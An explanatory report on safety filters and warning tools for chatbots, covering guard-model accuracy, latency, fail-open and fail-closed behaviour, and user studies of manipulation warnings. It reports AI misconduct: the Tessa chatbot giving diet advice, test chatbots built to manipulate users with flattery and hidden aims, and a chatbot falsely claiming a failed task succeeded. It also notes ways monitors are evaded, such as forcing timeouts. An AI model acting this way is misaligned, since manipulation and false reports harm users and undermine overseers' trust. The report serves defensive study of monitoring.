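Uber needed its own servers to reach that speed. Pal and colleagues also tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic over the internet, but these couldn't consistently answer within 100 milliseconds. A filter on the user's device avoids the network delay, and the conversation can stay on the device. Memory is the main obstacle. The smaller of OpenAI's two policy-reading models has 21 billion parameters, which would take up more than 10 gigabytes even at half a byte each. A guard model with 8 billion parameters would need about 4 gigabytes, which is manageable on a good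 laptop but a lot for a phone. Smaller models fit more easily but may be too inaccurate. The smallest one Uber tested, with 3 billion parameters, rejected between a third and a half of harmless requests.

*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) proposes a lighter solution for chatbots that run on the phone itself. The method adds a short learned input that steers the chatbot towards safe answers. This takes less than 1% more memory, whereas adding a guard model roughly doubles the resources needed. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider can't use it on ChatGPT.

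Many systems combine a filter that needs little computing power with one that needs more. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find conversations about topics such as self-harm, and a reasoning model then examines those more closely. Chen's system begins with word statistics on an ordinary processor and passes a question to a larger model only if its confidence is below 0.7. The first stage settled 123 of 130 questions in a live test. Chen chose the cut-off using separate examples, with a limit on the average delay and a rule that counts a false alarm as more than twice as bad as a miss. That rule suits a service for legal questions, which often mention crimes for innocent reasons, but many parents would want a miss to count as worse. The first stage reduced use of the larger model's specialised chip but didn't save time, because it took about 39 milliseconds and the larger model needs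 only 22 on that chip.

### Tessa and the filter designed in response

Tessa began as a scripted chatbot. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that its designers wrote the replies in advance, then reviewed about 52,000 comments from 2,409 users to find replies that had gone wrong. The scripts often failed when users wrote something unexpected. Tessa asked one user when they had felt best about their body, and the user answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa's standard reply praised them for recognising a moment of confidence.

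The designers replaced most of this praise with neutral wording and used software that detects whether a message is positive or negative. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that, because of this software, Tessa was never truly rule-based.

The weight-loss advice that led to the chatbot Tessa being taken offline came from a later addition. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. The National Eating Disorders Association took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. The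 association says Cass never told it about the feature, while Cass's founder says the change was part of their contract.

Reddy and Reddy describe Tessa as scripted to the end, which doesn't fit this account, but the error matters little for their proposal. A filter that checks the finished answer works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the answer, and the filter would still have been in place after an update that nobody had mentioned to the association.

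The filter first applies word rules, which stop obvious requests such as those for a calorie target. Everything else goes to a language model with a policy that forbids diet advice. In a single call, the model writes an answer and then a verdict in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. The verdict marks the answer as safe or unsafe and lists any violations. It comes last so that the model can consider the whole answer. If the request itself is harmful, the model leaves the answer blank.

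The surrounding software holds the answer back until the verdict arrives. It discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable, so the filter fails closed. It then searches approved answers again for forbidden words and numbers. If a user shows signs of a crisis, such as thoughts of suicide, the filter should refuse to answer and hand the case to a human.

Reddy and Reddy tested several versions on 100 prompts generated by GPT-4o-mini. Half were requests for diet advice or other unsafe content, and half were harmless. Gemma 2, a small Google model, wrote all the answers and judged them.

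| Version | Harmful prompts blocked, out of 50 | Time, relative to no protection | Tokens, relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safety instructions only | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Word rules only | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Separate check of the answer | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Answer and verdict in one call | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Instructions, word rules and separate checks of request and answer | 50 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

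Word rules missed almost half of the harmful prompts, even though the people who wrote the rules knew exactly what they were looking for. The perfect scores further down are harder to interpret because a filter that blocked every prompt would also score 50 out of 50, and Reddy and Reddy don't report how many of the harmless prompts each version blocked. For a version that checks only the request, they report 47 blocked harmful prompts in the text but 50 in the table. Even if we accept the perfect scores, 50 successes in a row are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

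That figure also only holds for prompts like the ones in the test. Real users make spelling mistakes, switch languages, drop hints over many messages and sometimes try to trick the filter. Reddy and Reddy deliberately left out deception because nobody had tried to trick Tessa. The prototype had no memory of earlier messages and couldn't hand anyone over to a human, so the test doesn't show whether the filter would get help to someone in a crisis. And because the same model wrote and judged the answers, it may have missed its own mistakes.

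Independent middleware can't easily copy the single-call design, because that design requires control over the instructions to the model that writes the answer. A relay can have that control, but a browser extension on ChatGPT's website normally doesn't. Most outside filters therefore need a separate model for the check. This costs more, but a different model is less likely to share the chatbot's blind spots.

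### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Reddy and Reddy's filter has to wait for the whole answer, but chatbots normally show an answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By the time the answer is finished, the user may have read most of it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, compare three ways for a filter to deal with this. Their formulas for the total time use the following symbols:

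- N is the number of tokens in the answer.
- v is the number of tokens the model writes per second.
- M is the number of chunks into which the filter divides the answer.
- D is the average time that one check takes, in seconds.
- T_dec is the time the model needs to write the answer without a filter, so T_dec = N/v.

If the filter checks the answer once at the end, the total time is T_dec + D, where T_dec is the time the model takes to generate the answer and D is the time each check takes. If the model stops after each of M chunks and waits for the verdict, the total time is T_dec + MD.

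SentGuard, their own filter, overlaps the two tasks. While it checks the first chunk, the model is already writing the second, which stays hidden until the filter has checked it too. Each chunk has N/M tokens and takes (N/M)/v seconds to write. A check only causes a delay if it takes longer than that. The last check always adds its full length because the model has nothing left to write in the meantime. The total time is therefore:

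T_dec + (M − 1) × max(0, D − (N/M)/v) + D

The average answer in Yu and colleagues' tests has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds to check each chunk. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, each 10-token chunk takes 0.2 seconds and the whole answer takes 3.2 seconds. SentGuard finishes each check well before the next chunk is ready, so only the last check delays the full answer, by 36 milliseconds. A slower filter that took 400 milliseconds per check would fall another 0.2 seconds behind on each of the first 15 chunks. With 0.4 seconds for the last check, the total delay would be 3.4 seconds.

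| Method | Total time if D = 36 ms | Total time if D = 400 ms | When the first text appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 3.24 s | 3.6 s | At the end |
| Model waits for each check | 3.78 s | 9.6 s | After 0.24 s or 0.6 s |
| Checks overlap with writing | 3.24 s | 6.6 s | After 0.24 s or 0.6 s |

Checking at the end is never slower than the other methods, but the user sees nothing until the check is done. An answer ten times as long would take more than half a minute to appear. The alternative is to show the text as it arrives and remove it if it fails the check. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call the time before the verdict an "exposure window". A teenager who asked for a calorie target could read it or take a screenshot before it disappeared.

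An outside filter usually can't make ChatGPT pause, so it can realistically either wait for the full answer or check the text while ChatGPT is still generating it. Checking during generation only works if the filter controls what the user sees, which is possible for a relay, an inspection proxy or an extension that hides new text. Apps that read the screen don't have that control.

A slow filter can keep up by checking larger chunks. *PolicyGuard*'s model takes 669 milliseconds per check, which would stretch the 16-chunk answer to almost 11 seconds. With four chunks of 40 tokens, each chunk takes 0.8 seconds to write, which is longer than the check, so the total falls to about 3.9 seconds. However, the first text appears only after about 1.5 seconds, and the rest arrives in blocks.

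These numbers are optimistic for an outside filter. Yu and colleagues calculated the delays by replaying finished answers, and their D covers only the guard model's own processing. A filter that sends text to a server also has to wait for a network round trip for every chunk. The formula also uses an average, but one slow check can hold up everything behind it. Faster chatbots are harder to keep up with. At 320 tokens per second, a chatbot writes a chunk in 31 milliseconds, and even SentGuard falls slightly behind.

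Checking in chunks also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. If each check independently had a 1% false alarm rate, 16 checks would interrupt about 15% of harmless answers. The real figure should be lower because successive checks cover much of the same text. Kavumba and colleagues reduce the risk by requiring two "unsafe" verdicts in a row in most of their tests. SentGuard has a third verdict, "uncertain", which an operator can treat as unsafe to catch more harm or as safe to avoid false alarms.

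A filter can release the start of an answer that turns harmful later, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't take that text back. Kavumba and colleagues try to spot such answers early with StreamGuard, a model that predicts where an answer is heading. They took unfinished answers, had four language models complete each one four times, and used another model to score how harmful the results were. They then trained StreamGuard to predict the average score. It can therefore give a high score to "To build a bomb, first you must", although the text contains no instructions yet. StreamGuard needs less than 10 milliseconds per decision. It will sometimes stop an answer that would have turned out fine.

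Providers can also attach a small classifier to the chatbot's internal calculations, which is fast because the chatbot has already done most of the computation the classifier needs. Outsiders can't access these calculations, so they have to judge the text alone.

### When the filter breaks

Sometimes a filter reaches no verdict because it has crashed, lost its connection or run out of time. It then has to either fail open and let the text through unchecked, or fail closed and block everything until it works again. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security system for language models, fails closed by default on the grounds that preventing harm matters more than constant availability.

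Such failures can be common. In *PolicyGuard*'s largest test, 93 of 927 verdicts were not valid JSON, and the software had to extract them another way. Under Reddy and Reddy's rule, which discards any answer with an unreadable verdict, the filter would have blocked one message in ten because of formatting. Time limits cause similar failures. One check in twenty took about 2.4 seconds or longer, so with a two-second limit, at least 5% of messages would go through unchecked or be discarded, depending on how the filter handles a timeout.

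When a filter fails open, an unchecked answer can reach the person it should protect, and a parent may never find out. A teenager who wants to get around the filter also has a reason to break it, perhaps by pasting in a text so long that the check times out. When the filter fails closed, it blocks everyone with a harmless question, and someone in distress could lose a helpful answer. Complaints about blocked homework also give the filter's maker a commercial reason to let it fail open.

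If a site redesign stops an extension from finding the answers, the extension fails open, whatever its maker intended. To fail closed, it would have to hide the whole conversation by default and reveal only the text it has approved.

*Countermind* also has a reduced mode for when a less important part breaks. Similarly, a family filter that lost contact with its language model could fall back on word rules stored on the device and show a helpline number whenever a message mentioned self-harm. It could also let homework questions through and block questions about suicide or extreme diets, though it would have to rely on the word rules to tell them apart.

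## How often are the filters right?

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general language models and four guard models to find out which mistakes different filters make. The test used about 200 items from each of seven public safety datasets, ranging from questions for a chatbot to hostile statements about social groups. Roughly half of the items were harmful, and each model had to decide whether to flag each item.

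Some of the general models made opposite errors. Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of the harmless items, including someone's account of coming out to their parents. OLMo 2 flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

On average, the guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but two of the guard models missed a lot of harm. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

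| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6 |

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlap with two of the datasets. The six general models are small and fairly old. GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu included for reference, had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 19.4%.

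Trivial details of the instructions can also change how general models perform. Hu used the letters A and B for "flag" and "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters in a smaller test, Gemma 2 went from mostly raising false alarms to mostly missing harm on two of three datasets.

### Rare harm and false alarms

About half of the items in Hu's test are harmful, but most of what a chatbot writes is harmless. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 replies are harmful. With the error rates in the table, Llama Guard 3 would catch about 66 of them and raise about 4,795 false alarms among the other 99,900 replies, so about one alarm in 74 would be right. WildGuard would catch about 89 harmful replies but raise about 13,087 false alarms, so one alarm in 148 would be right.

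In general, the share of alarms that are right is:

hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

Here h is the share of replies that are harmful, c is the share of harmful replies that the filter catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. The rarer harm is, the more the false alarms dominate:

| Share of replies that are harmful | Llama Guard 3: alarms that are right | WildGuard: alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 87% |
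| 10% | 60% | 43% |
| 1% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

A teenager who gets 50 replies a day gets about 1,500 a month. If one in 1,000 is harmful, Llama Guard 3 would catch about one harmful reply a month and raise 72 false alarms. That is more than two false alarms a day, and a parent who received them would probably soon stop reading the alerts.

If the filter blocks replies instead, the family loses about 73 harmless replies for each harmful one it catches. The filter is worth having only if a harmful reply is more than 73 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Many parents would accept that tradeoff to block suicide instructions, but not to block swearing.

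The meaning of a filter's score also depends on how common harm is. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on a test in which half of the items are harmful. On that test, a score of 0.8 means the odds are 4 to 1 that an item is harmful. If only one in 1,000 replies in actual use is harmful, and the replies otherwise resemble the test items, the same score means odds of 4 to 999, or a probability of about 0.4%. To block every reply with at least a 20% chance of being harmful, a parent would have to set the threshold at about 0.996 rather than 0.2.

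False-alarm rates are probably lower in ordinary conversations, because safety datasets contain many harmless items that sound dangerous. One of Hu's seven datasets, XSTest, includes harmless questions written to catch overcautious models. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as filters on general questions, and the best flagged only about 1%. But in the example of 100,000 replies, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 999 false alarms, about ten times the number of harmful replies.

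### Newer guard models

HaloGuard 2.0, a guard model published in November 2026, checks an answer token by token as the chatbot writes it. With 0.8 billion parameters, it would need about 0.4 gigabytes of memory, which many phones have available.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) compare their filter of the same name with others by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a filter catches most harmful content and most of what it flags is harmful. On six English datasets of chatbot answers, HaloGuard 2.0 averages 83.6, while WildGuard, a 2024 filter almost nine times as large, averages 81.4. Filters for English have therefore become much smaller in two years but only slightly more accurate.

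Guards that read a written policy have also become smaller. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 3 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. Its average F1 of 84.9 equals that of OpenAI's policy-reading model, which has about 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's model scores higher on a test of unfamiliar policies, 94.1 to 91.3.

HaloGuard 2.0 flags 14.3% of the harmless answers in its makers' test and misses 19.5% of the harmful ones. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards in English and Chinese, and the best one for chatbot answers flagged 14.8% of the harmless answers and missed 10.6% of the harmful ones. Together with WildGuard's results in Hu's test, these figures suggest that good guards flag about one in seven harmless items on such tests and miss between a tenth and a fifth of the harmful ones.

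Some of these errors are labeling errors in the datasets. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an earlier version of their guard and concluded that the dataset's label was wrong in 19.4% of them. But they used the guard's mistakes on these datasets to design more training data, so its scores on new text may be lower.

Lenin and colleagues also found that the verdicts of an early version of their guard depended mostly on the prompt, not the answer. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. One answer in each pair turned harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless one.

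The likely cause was the training data, in which 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well in training by using only the question. If a teenager asked a chatbot about overdoses, a filter with this fault might hide a helpline number as readily as dangerous advice. Lenin and colleagues reduced the problem by training the guard on more pairs of this kind.

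### Misleading wording and unfamiliar harms

Wang and colleagues' test covers 183,977 text, image, audio and video items from 37 sources. The results vary a lot between datasets. The 15 models have an average F1 of 91 on BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers, but 65 on ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations with chatbots. Part of the gap may be due to the datasets having different shares of harmful items, which affects F1. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of the harmful text disguised with a cipher, while OmniGuard, a dedicated guard model, caught none of it.

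Many of the models reacted to superficial wording. Wang and colleagues paired harmless pictures with instructions that often appear in attacks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. The models flagged 46% of these pairs on average, with individual rates ranging from 2% to 89%.

In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the content with blank images, silence or filler words. Most models flagged few or none of these items, but one, MultiGuard, flagged 90% of the filler text. It also had the highest score of all 15 models for catching jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a filter's decisions depend on what the content means.

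Filters also have to deal with kinds of harm that their developers didn't anticipate. This is difficult to test with existing guards, because they may already have seen most known harms in training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guards on a deliberately narrow set of examples. They set the threshold so that a guard flagged 1% of harmless conversations of a familiar kind, then tested it on seven kinds of failure that were missing from its training data. One of these guards, based on Google's Gemma 2, had the following results:

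| Kind of failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% |
| Secret use of other software | 2.8% |
| Lies about software that failed or didn't exist | 0.6% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% |

Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8%, but this includes the familiar harms. The average for the seven unfamiliar kinds is only 31%. A commercial guard would probably do better because its makers would train it on more kinds of harm. But when Feng and colleagues added some of the missing kinds to the training data, the guard improved on only some of the others.

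They had more success with a second detector that measures how unusual a conversation is compared with the training data. The best combination caught 39% of the unfamiliar failures on average. But it flagged 98% of harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had machine-translated into Swahili, because Swahili differed from the training data. With a similar combination, 20 Swahili examples were enough to reduce this rate to about 8%.

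### Languages other than English

Lenin and colleagues also made a multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 and tested it on the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages, so differences in the results are unlikely to come from the topics. The guard missed 4.6% of the harmful answers in English, 12% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.7% in English to 10% in Thai and 12.8% in Hindi. The ten other European languages had an average miss rate of 5.8%, close to that of English.

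*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an earlier guard from the same company, attributes such gaps to too little training in the language rather than an inability to reason across languages. If that is right, more training examples in those languages should help, and guards have improved more in other languages than in English. On the same 17-language test, WildGuard has an F1 of 63.5 and the new HaloGuard has 83.1.

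In Wu and colleagues' test, 17 of the 18 guards scored higher on Chinese answers than on English ones. However, the Chinese and English prompts were separate samples, so the Chinese ones may have been easier to judge.

A change of language may affect large general models less than small ones. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compares filters for AI agents in German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The small model Nemotron 3 Nano 4B changed its verdict on about 11% of the items in Swahili and Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B showed no shift in their error rates in any of the languages. A family that speaks Swahili at home might be better off with a filter based on a large model, although that usually means sending the conversations to a server.

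Filters can also have trouble with teenagers who mix two languages in one sentence. Each of HaloGuard's training examples is in a single language, and Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that the guard only partly covers mixed text.

### A filter for companion chatbots

Some parents worry more about a chatbot making their child emotionally dependent than about explicit text. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter for this called SHIELD. SHIELD gives a general language model written instructions to look for problems such as a chatbot claiming to have real feelings, using guilt to prolong a conversation or discouraging the user from seeing friends. It issues a warning if it finds one.

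To test SHIELD, Ben-Zion and colleagues had several language models write 100 prompts. Ninety dealt with five kinds of unhealthy relationship, and ten were technical questions for comparison. Five chatbot models answered the prompts, which produced 498 usable conversations with one prompt and one reply each. A team member with experience as a psychotherapist judged which replies were inappropriate.

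Without SHIELD, between 10% and 16% of the replies were inappropriate, depending on the chatbot. SHIELD reduced this to between 3% and 8%, if every flagged reply is counted as dealt with. Overall, it caught 38 of 64 inappropriate replies and wrongly flagged 22 of 433 appropriate ones (about 5%). No users took part, so the test can't show whether the warnings would protect anyone.

About 63% of SHIELD's alarms were right, but this is because the prompts provoked so many inappropriate replies. If only one reply in 1,000 were inappropriate, about one alarm in 86 would be right at the same error rates.

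SHIELD caught 59% of the inappropriate replies when its instructions defined each kind of problem, but only 30% when they just named the problems. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made guard model, caught none, probably because its developers had trained it to detect other kinds of harm. An "AI safety filter" that a parent relies on may therefore not cover emotional manipulation.

Single replies are also a poor test of emotional dependence, which can develop over weeks or months, as Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge. A message such as "I missed you today" may be harmless once but manipulative when a lonely user has heard it fifty times and is trying to log off.

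### What an outside filter doesn't know

Providers have information about a conversation that an outside filter usually lacks. One example is the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation begins, which users normally can't see. It may tell the model to assist security researchers or to play a jealous boyfriend. Calvi and colleagues point out that the same text can be appropriate in a cybersecurity tool and very harmful in a mental health service, yet most guards would give it the same label in both.

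Many chatbots also remember facts about the user and can draw on earlier chats. If someone tells a chatbot in March that they are recovering from anorexia, it may take that into account in June, but a browser extension that reads only the current page can't. Missing context can also cause false alarms. Lenin and colleagues mention a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds. The chatbot may know the user's job from an earlier conversation, but the filter has only the question.

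Outside filters normally can't read the model's full reasoning either. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to do so in its reasoning but refuses in its answer. A filter that sees only the refusal misses little here, because the user doesn't see the reasoning either.

Hidden information matters more when the chatbot is lying. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a chatbot tries and fails to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list, then tells the user that it worked. Their guard caught fewer than 1% of such lies, even though it had access to the error message. A filter given only the final answer could not detect the lie.

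Most safety tests barely measure these mistakes, because the people or models that labelled the items generally saw the same short text as the filter. Real error rates could therefore be higher than the measured ones, even though ordinary conversations contain fewer trick questions than the tests do.

An outside filter can also use information that the provider doesn't have. A parent could enter the child's age or diagnosis, and software on the device could track a worrying topic from one chatbot to another. The provider's filter may catch some of what the outside one misses, as long as the two don't miss the same things.

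### From models to products

All of these tests were of models or prototypes, not the products that parents, schools and employers buy. A product can do worse than the model inside it, for example if some conversations never reach the filter. It can also do better if its maker has chosen the threshold carefully or has people check the alarms. So even a buyer who knows that a product uses a good guard model doesn't know how often the product is right.

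Companies' own statistics can at least put limits on the filters' error rates. Klein reported that Securly flagged roughly 2% of student interactions for possible violence, bullying or self-harm. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate for these topics would be only about 2%, well below Llama Guard 3's rate in Hu's test. But if only one interaction in 1,000 was truly worrying, at most about one flag in 20 could have been right. Someone would have to review a random sample of the flags to find out how many were right, and a sample of the conversations Securly didn't flag to estimate the miss rate.

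An outside tester could measure false alarms more easily by sending a product ordinary, harmless messages. If the filter flagged none of about 3,000 such messages, its false-alarm rate for them would very likely be below 0.1%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, with Llama Guard 3's miss rate and one harmful reply in 1,000, about two alarms in five would be right instead of one in 74.

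## Do warnings and referrals change what people do?

A filter can block a harmful answer without the user's cooperation, but warnings, referrals and alerts only work if someone responds to them. Even if the filter issues them in all the right cases, they may not change what anyone does.

Warnings also have to counter advice that people tend to follow. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues with 6,474 people, up to 79% of participants followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026), by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, cites this trial and tests whether a separate program can help people resist a manipulative chatbot.

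### Warnings during the conversation

AI Watchdog appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat window. A classifier checks each exchange for five kinds of manipulation: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. When it finds one, the dog barks and a short message appears with the name of the suspected tactic and a prompt to reconsider, but AI Watchdog doesn't change the chatbot's answer.

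The 150 participants, all in the United States, planned a week in Paris and then researched a presentation on social media. They used a chatbot based on GPT-4o that sent each of them 28 messages. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had scripted ten of these to be manipulative, and participants made a choice after each of the ten. In one, the chatbot praised a hotel that had lower Google ratings and a higher price than another hotel nearby. Picking the praised hotel counted as complying.

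The study had five groups of 30 people. One group got no help. Two groups read a briefing about the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups got warnings from the barking dog. One group could dismiss the warnings, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

| Group | Steered choices in which people complied | Manipulative messages that people flagged | Corrected p-value for compliance, compared with no help |
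|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% | – |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% | 0.073 |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% | 0.073 |
| Warning, no reply needed | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.004 |
| Warning, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% | 0.147 |

Only the warnings that needed no reply reduced compliance significantly, by 18 percentage points. Because the groups were so small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 28 points. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warnings.

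Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the written reply to work best. All four kinds of help lowered compliance somewhat, and none differed significantly from the others, so the results don't show that a written reply makes warnings useless. Compliance was also a secondary measure. The main measure was the number of manipulative messages people flagged, which no kind of help raised significantly.

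The compliance figure covers only the steered choices, so it doesn't show whether people saw through the suggestions or had become wary of everything. The dog barked often enough to make people wary. In the group that could dismiss its warnings, it flagged an average of about 8.7 of the ten scripted messages, but also 4.1 of the other 18. Most of those 4.1 warnings were probably false alarms, since human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the unscripted messages they checked. About a third of all warnings were therefore wrong, even though more than a third of the chatbot's messages were manipulative. If only one message in 100 were manipulative, about one warning in 27 would be right at the same error rates.

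### Resisting without noticing

Participants could click a small flag next to any message they considered manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. When asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, people who could dismiss the warnings averaged 3.1 on a seven-point scale, which was not significantly different from the average of 3.5 in the group without help.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a brief warning may trigger quick, almost automatic caution, while writing a reply uses up attention that people need to judge the chatbot's message. People who have to reply may even talk themselves into accepting the suggestion. The group that had to reply flagged none of the messages that favoured a brand and complied with them more than any other group. But the experiment didn't measure attention or reasoning, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference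 in compliance was statistically significant.

Using flags to measure noticing may also explain part of the result. Someone the dog has just warned has little reason to flag the same message, and flagging doesn't help with planning a trip. The groups were also too small to reveal a modest increase in noticing.

People can also notice manipulation and still go along with it. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human feelings or memories more often than any other tactic, in 14% of cases, yet they accepted 73% of the suggestions that followed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a similar result from a shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues, in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted product. In five studies by Pennycook and colleagues with 7,286 people, training against emotional manipulation made participants better at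 identifying it, but it improved their ability to tell true from false only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

One reason for this gap is that a manipulative message can contain a good suggestion. If a chatbot flatters a traveller and then recommends a museum, the traveller may still want to see the museum. In eight of the ten steered choices, participants accepted or declined a suggestion, and declining wasn't necessarily the better decision. The hotel choice is more informative because participants could check that one hotel had worse ratings and cost more.

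### Warnings that explain the tactic

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings on 488 people. Each participant rated how true a statement was from 0 to 100, discussed the topic with a chatbot for seven to ten messages, and then rated the statement again. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

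About half of the participants also had DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulative tactics. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupts to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative, then shows a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users can click on the reply to highlight the manipulative phrase and read how it may influence them and which hidden aim it may serve.

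People without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot promoted, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points. DISARM also reduced trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

Most users still didn't confront the chatbot. In the DISARM group, 40.5% of messages to the chatbot showed no resistance, and only 4.6% challenged its motives. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but this doesn't show that resisting protected the others, who may have resisted because they were already harder to persuade.

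The effect would probably be smaller in everyday use. Smith and colleagues chose the statements on which an earlier study had found the largest changes in belief, and they used only harmful aims, which had also produced the largest changes. They also tested all the parts of DISARM together, so the general notice may have produced much of the effect.

If the general notice was enough, an outside tool could display one without having to detect manipulation. But the notice would also appear in conversations with honest chatbots. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results don't show how much good advice people would reject after seeing it.

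### What a monitor can tell from the text

DISARM's labels were accurate because they came from the manipulative chatbot's own plans. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it would use, if any, and the hidden aim behind it. An outside tool has only the text of the conversation, and a company that made its chatbot manipulative would have no reason to share such plans.

Smith and colleagues also tried to label the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand, and a language model labelled the same replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

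kappa = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the share of cases in which two labellers agree and e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The model's kappa with the human labellers was 0.010 to 0.106, compared with 0.352 to 0.486 among the humans.

If two labellers each called half of the replies manipulative, they would agree on 50% of them by chance. The model's kappa of 0.106 would mean agreement on about 55%, barely better than chance. The kappa of 0.486 between people would mean agreement on about 74%, so even people often disagreed.

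AI Watchdog's classifier also had only the text, but it agreed with the script on about 80% of messages. Its task was much easier because Poonsiriwong and colleagues told their chatbot to describe the favoured option in two or three warm sentences and the alternative in exactly one plain sentence. They then told the classifier to look for several sentences about one option and one about the other. DISARM's chatbot could choose from 17 tactics, and Smith and colleagues had made it subtler after people who tried an early version noticed the manipulation without help.

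An outside monitor will therefore probably catch clumsy manipulation but miss the kind that users most need help with. A better classifier may be possible, since Smith and colleagues gave up after their small pilot. But its developers would have to train and test it on human labels, and people agree only moderately about what counts as manipulation.

Both experiments also took place in chat windows that the researchers had built, not on a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT. The participants had little at stake, since nobody had to pay for the worse hotel or stay in it. On a commercial chatbot, a warning tool would have to deal with app restrictions and page redesigns, and most of the conversations it checked would contain no planned manipulation.

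### Fact-checks beside the answer

Factual errors should be easier to warn about than manipulation because a tool can compare the answer with a source. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on it significantly less. Several made few changes to the AI's text because they were short of time. AI Watchdog had the opposite result, with a clearer effect on behaviour than on opinions.

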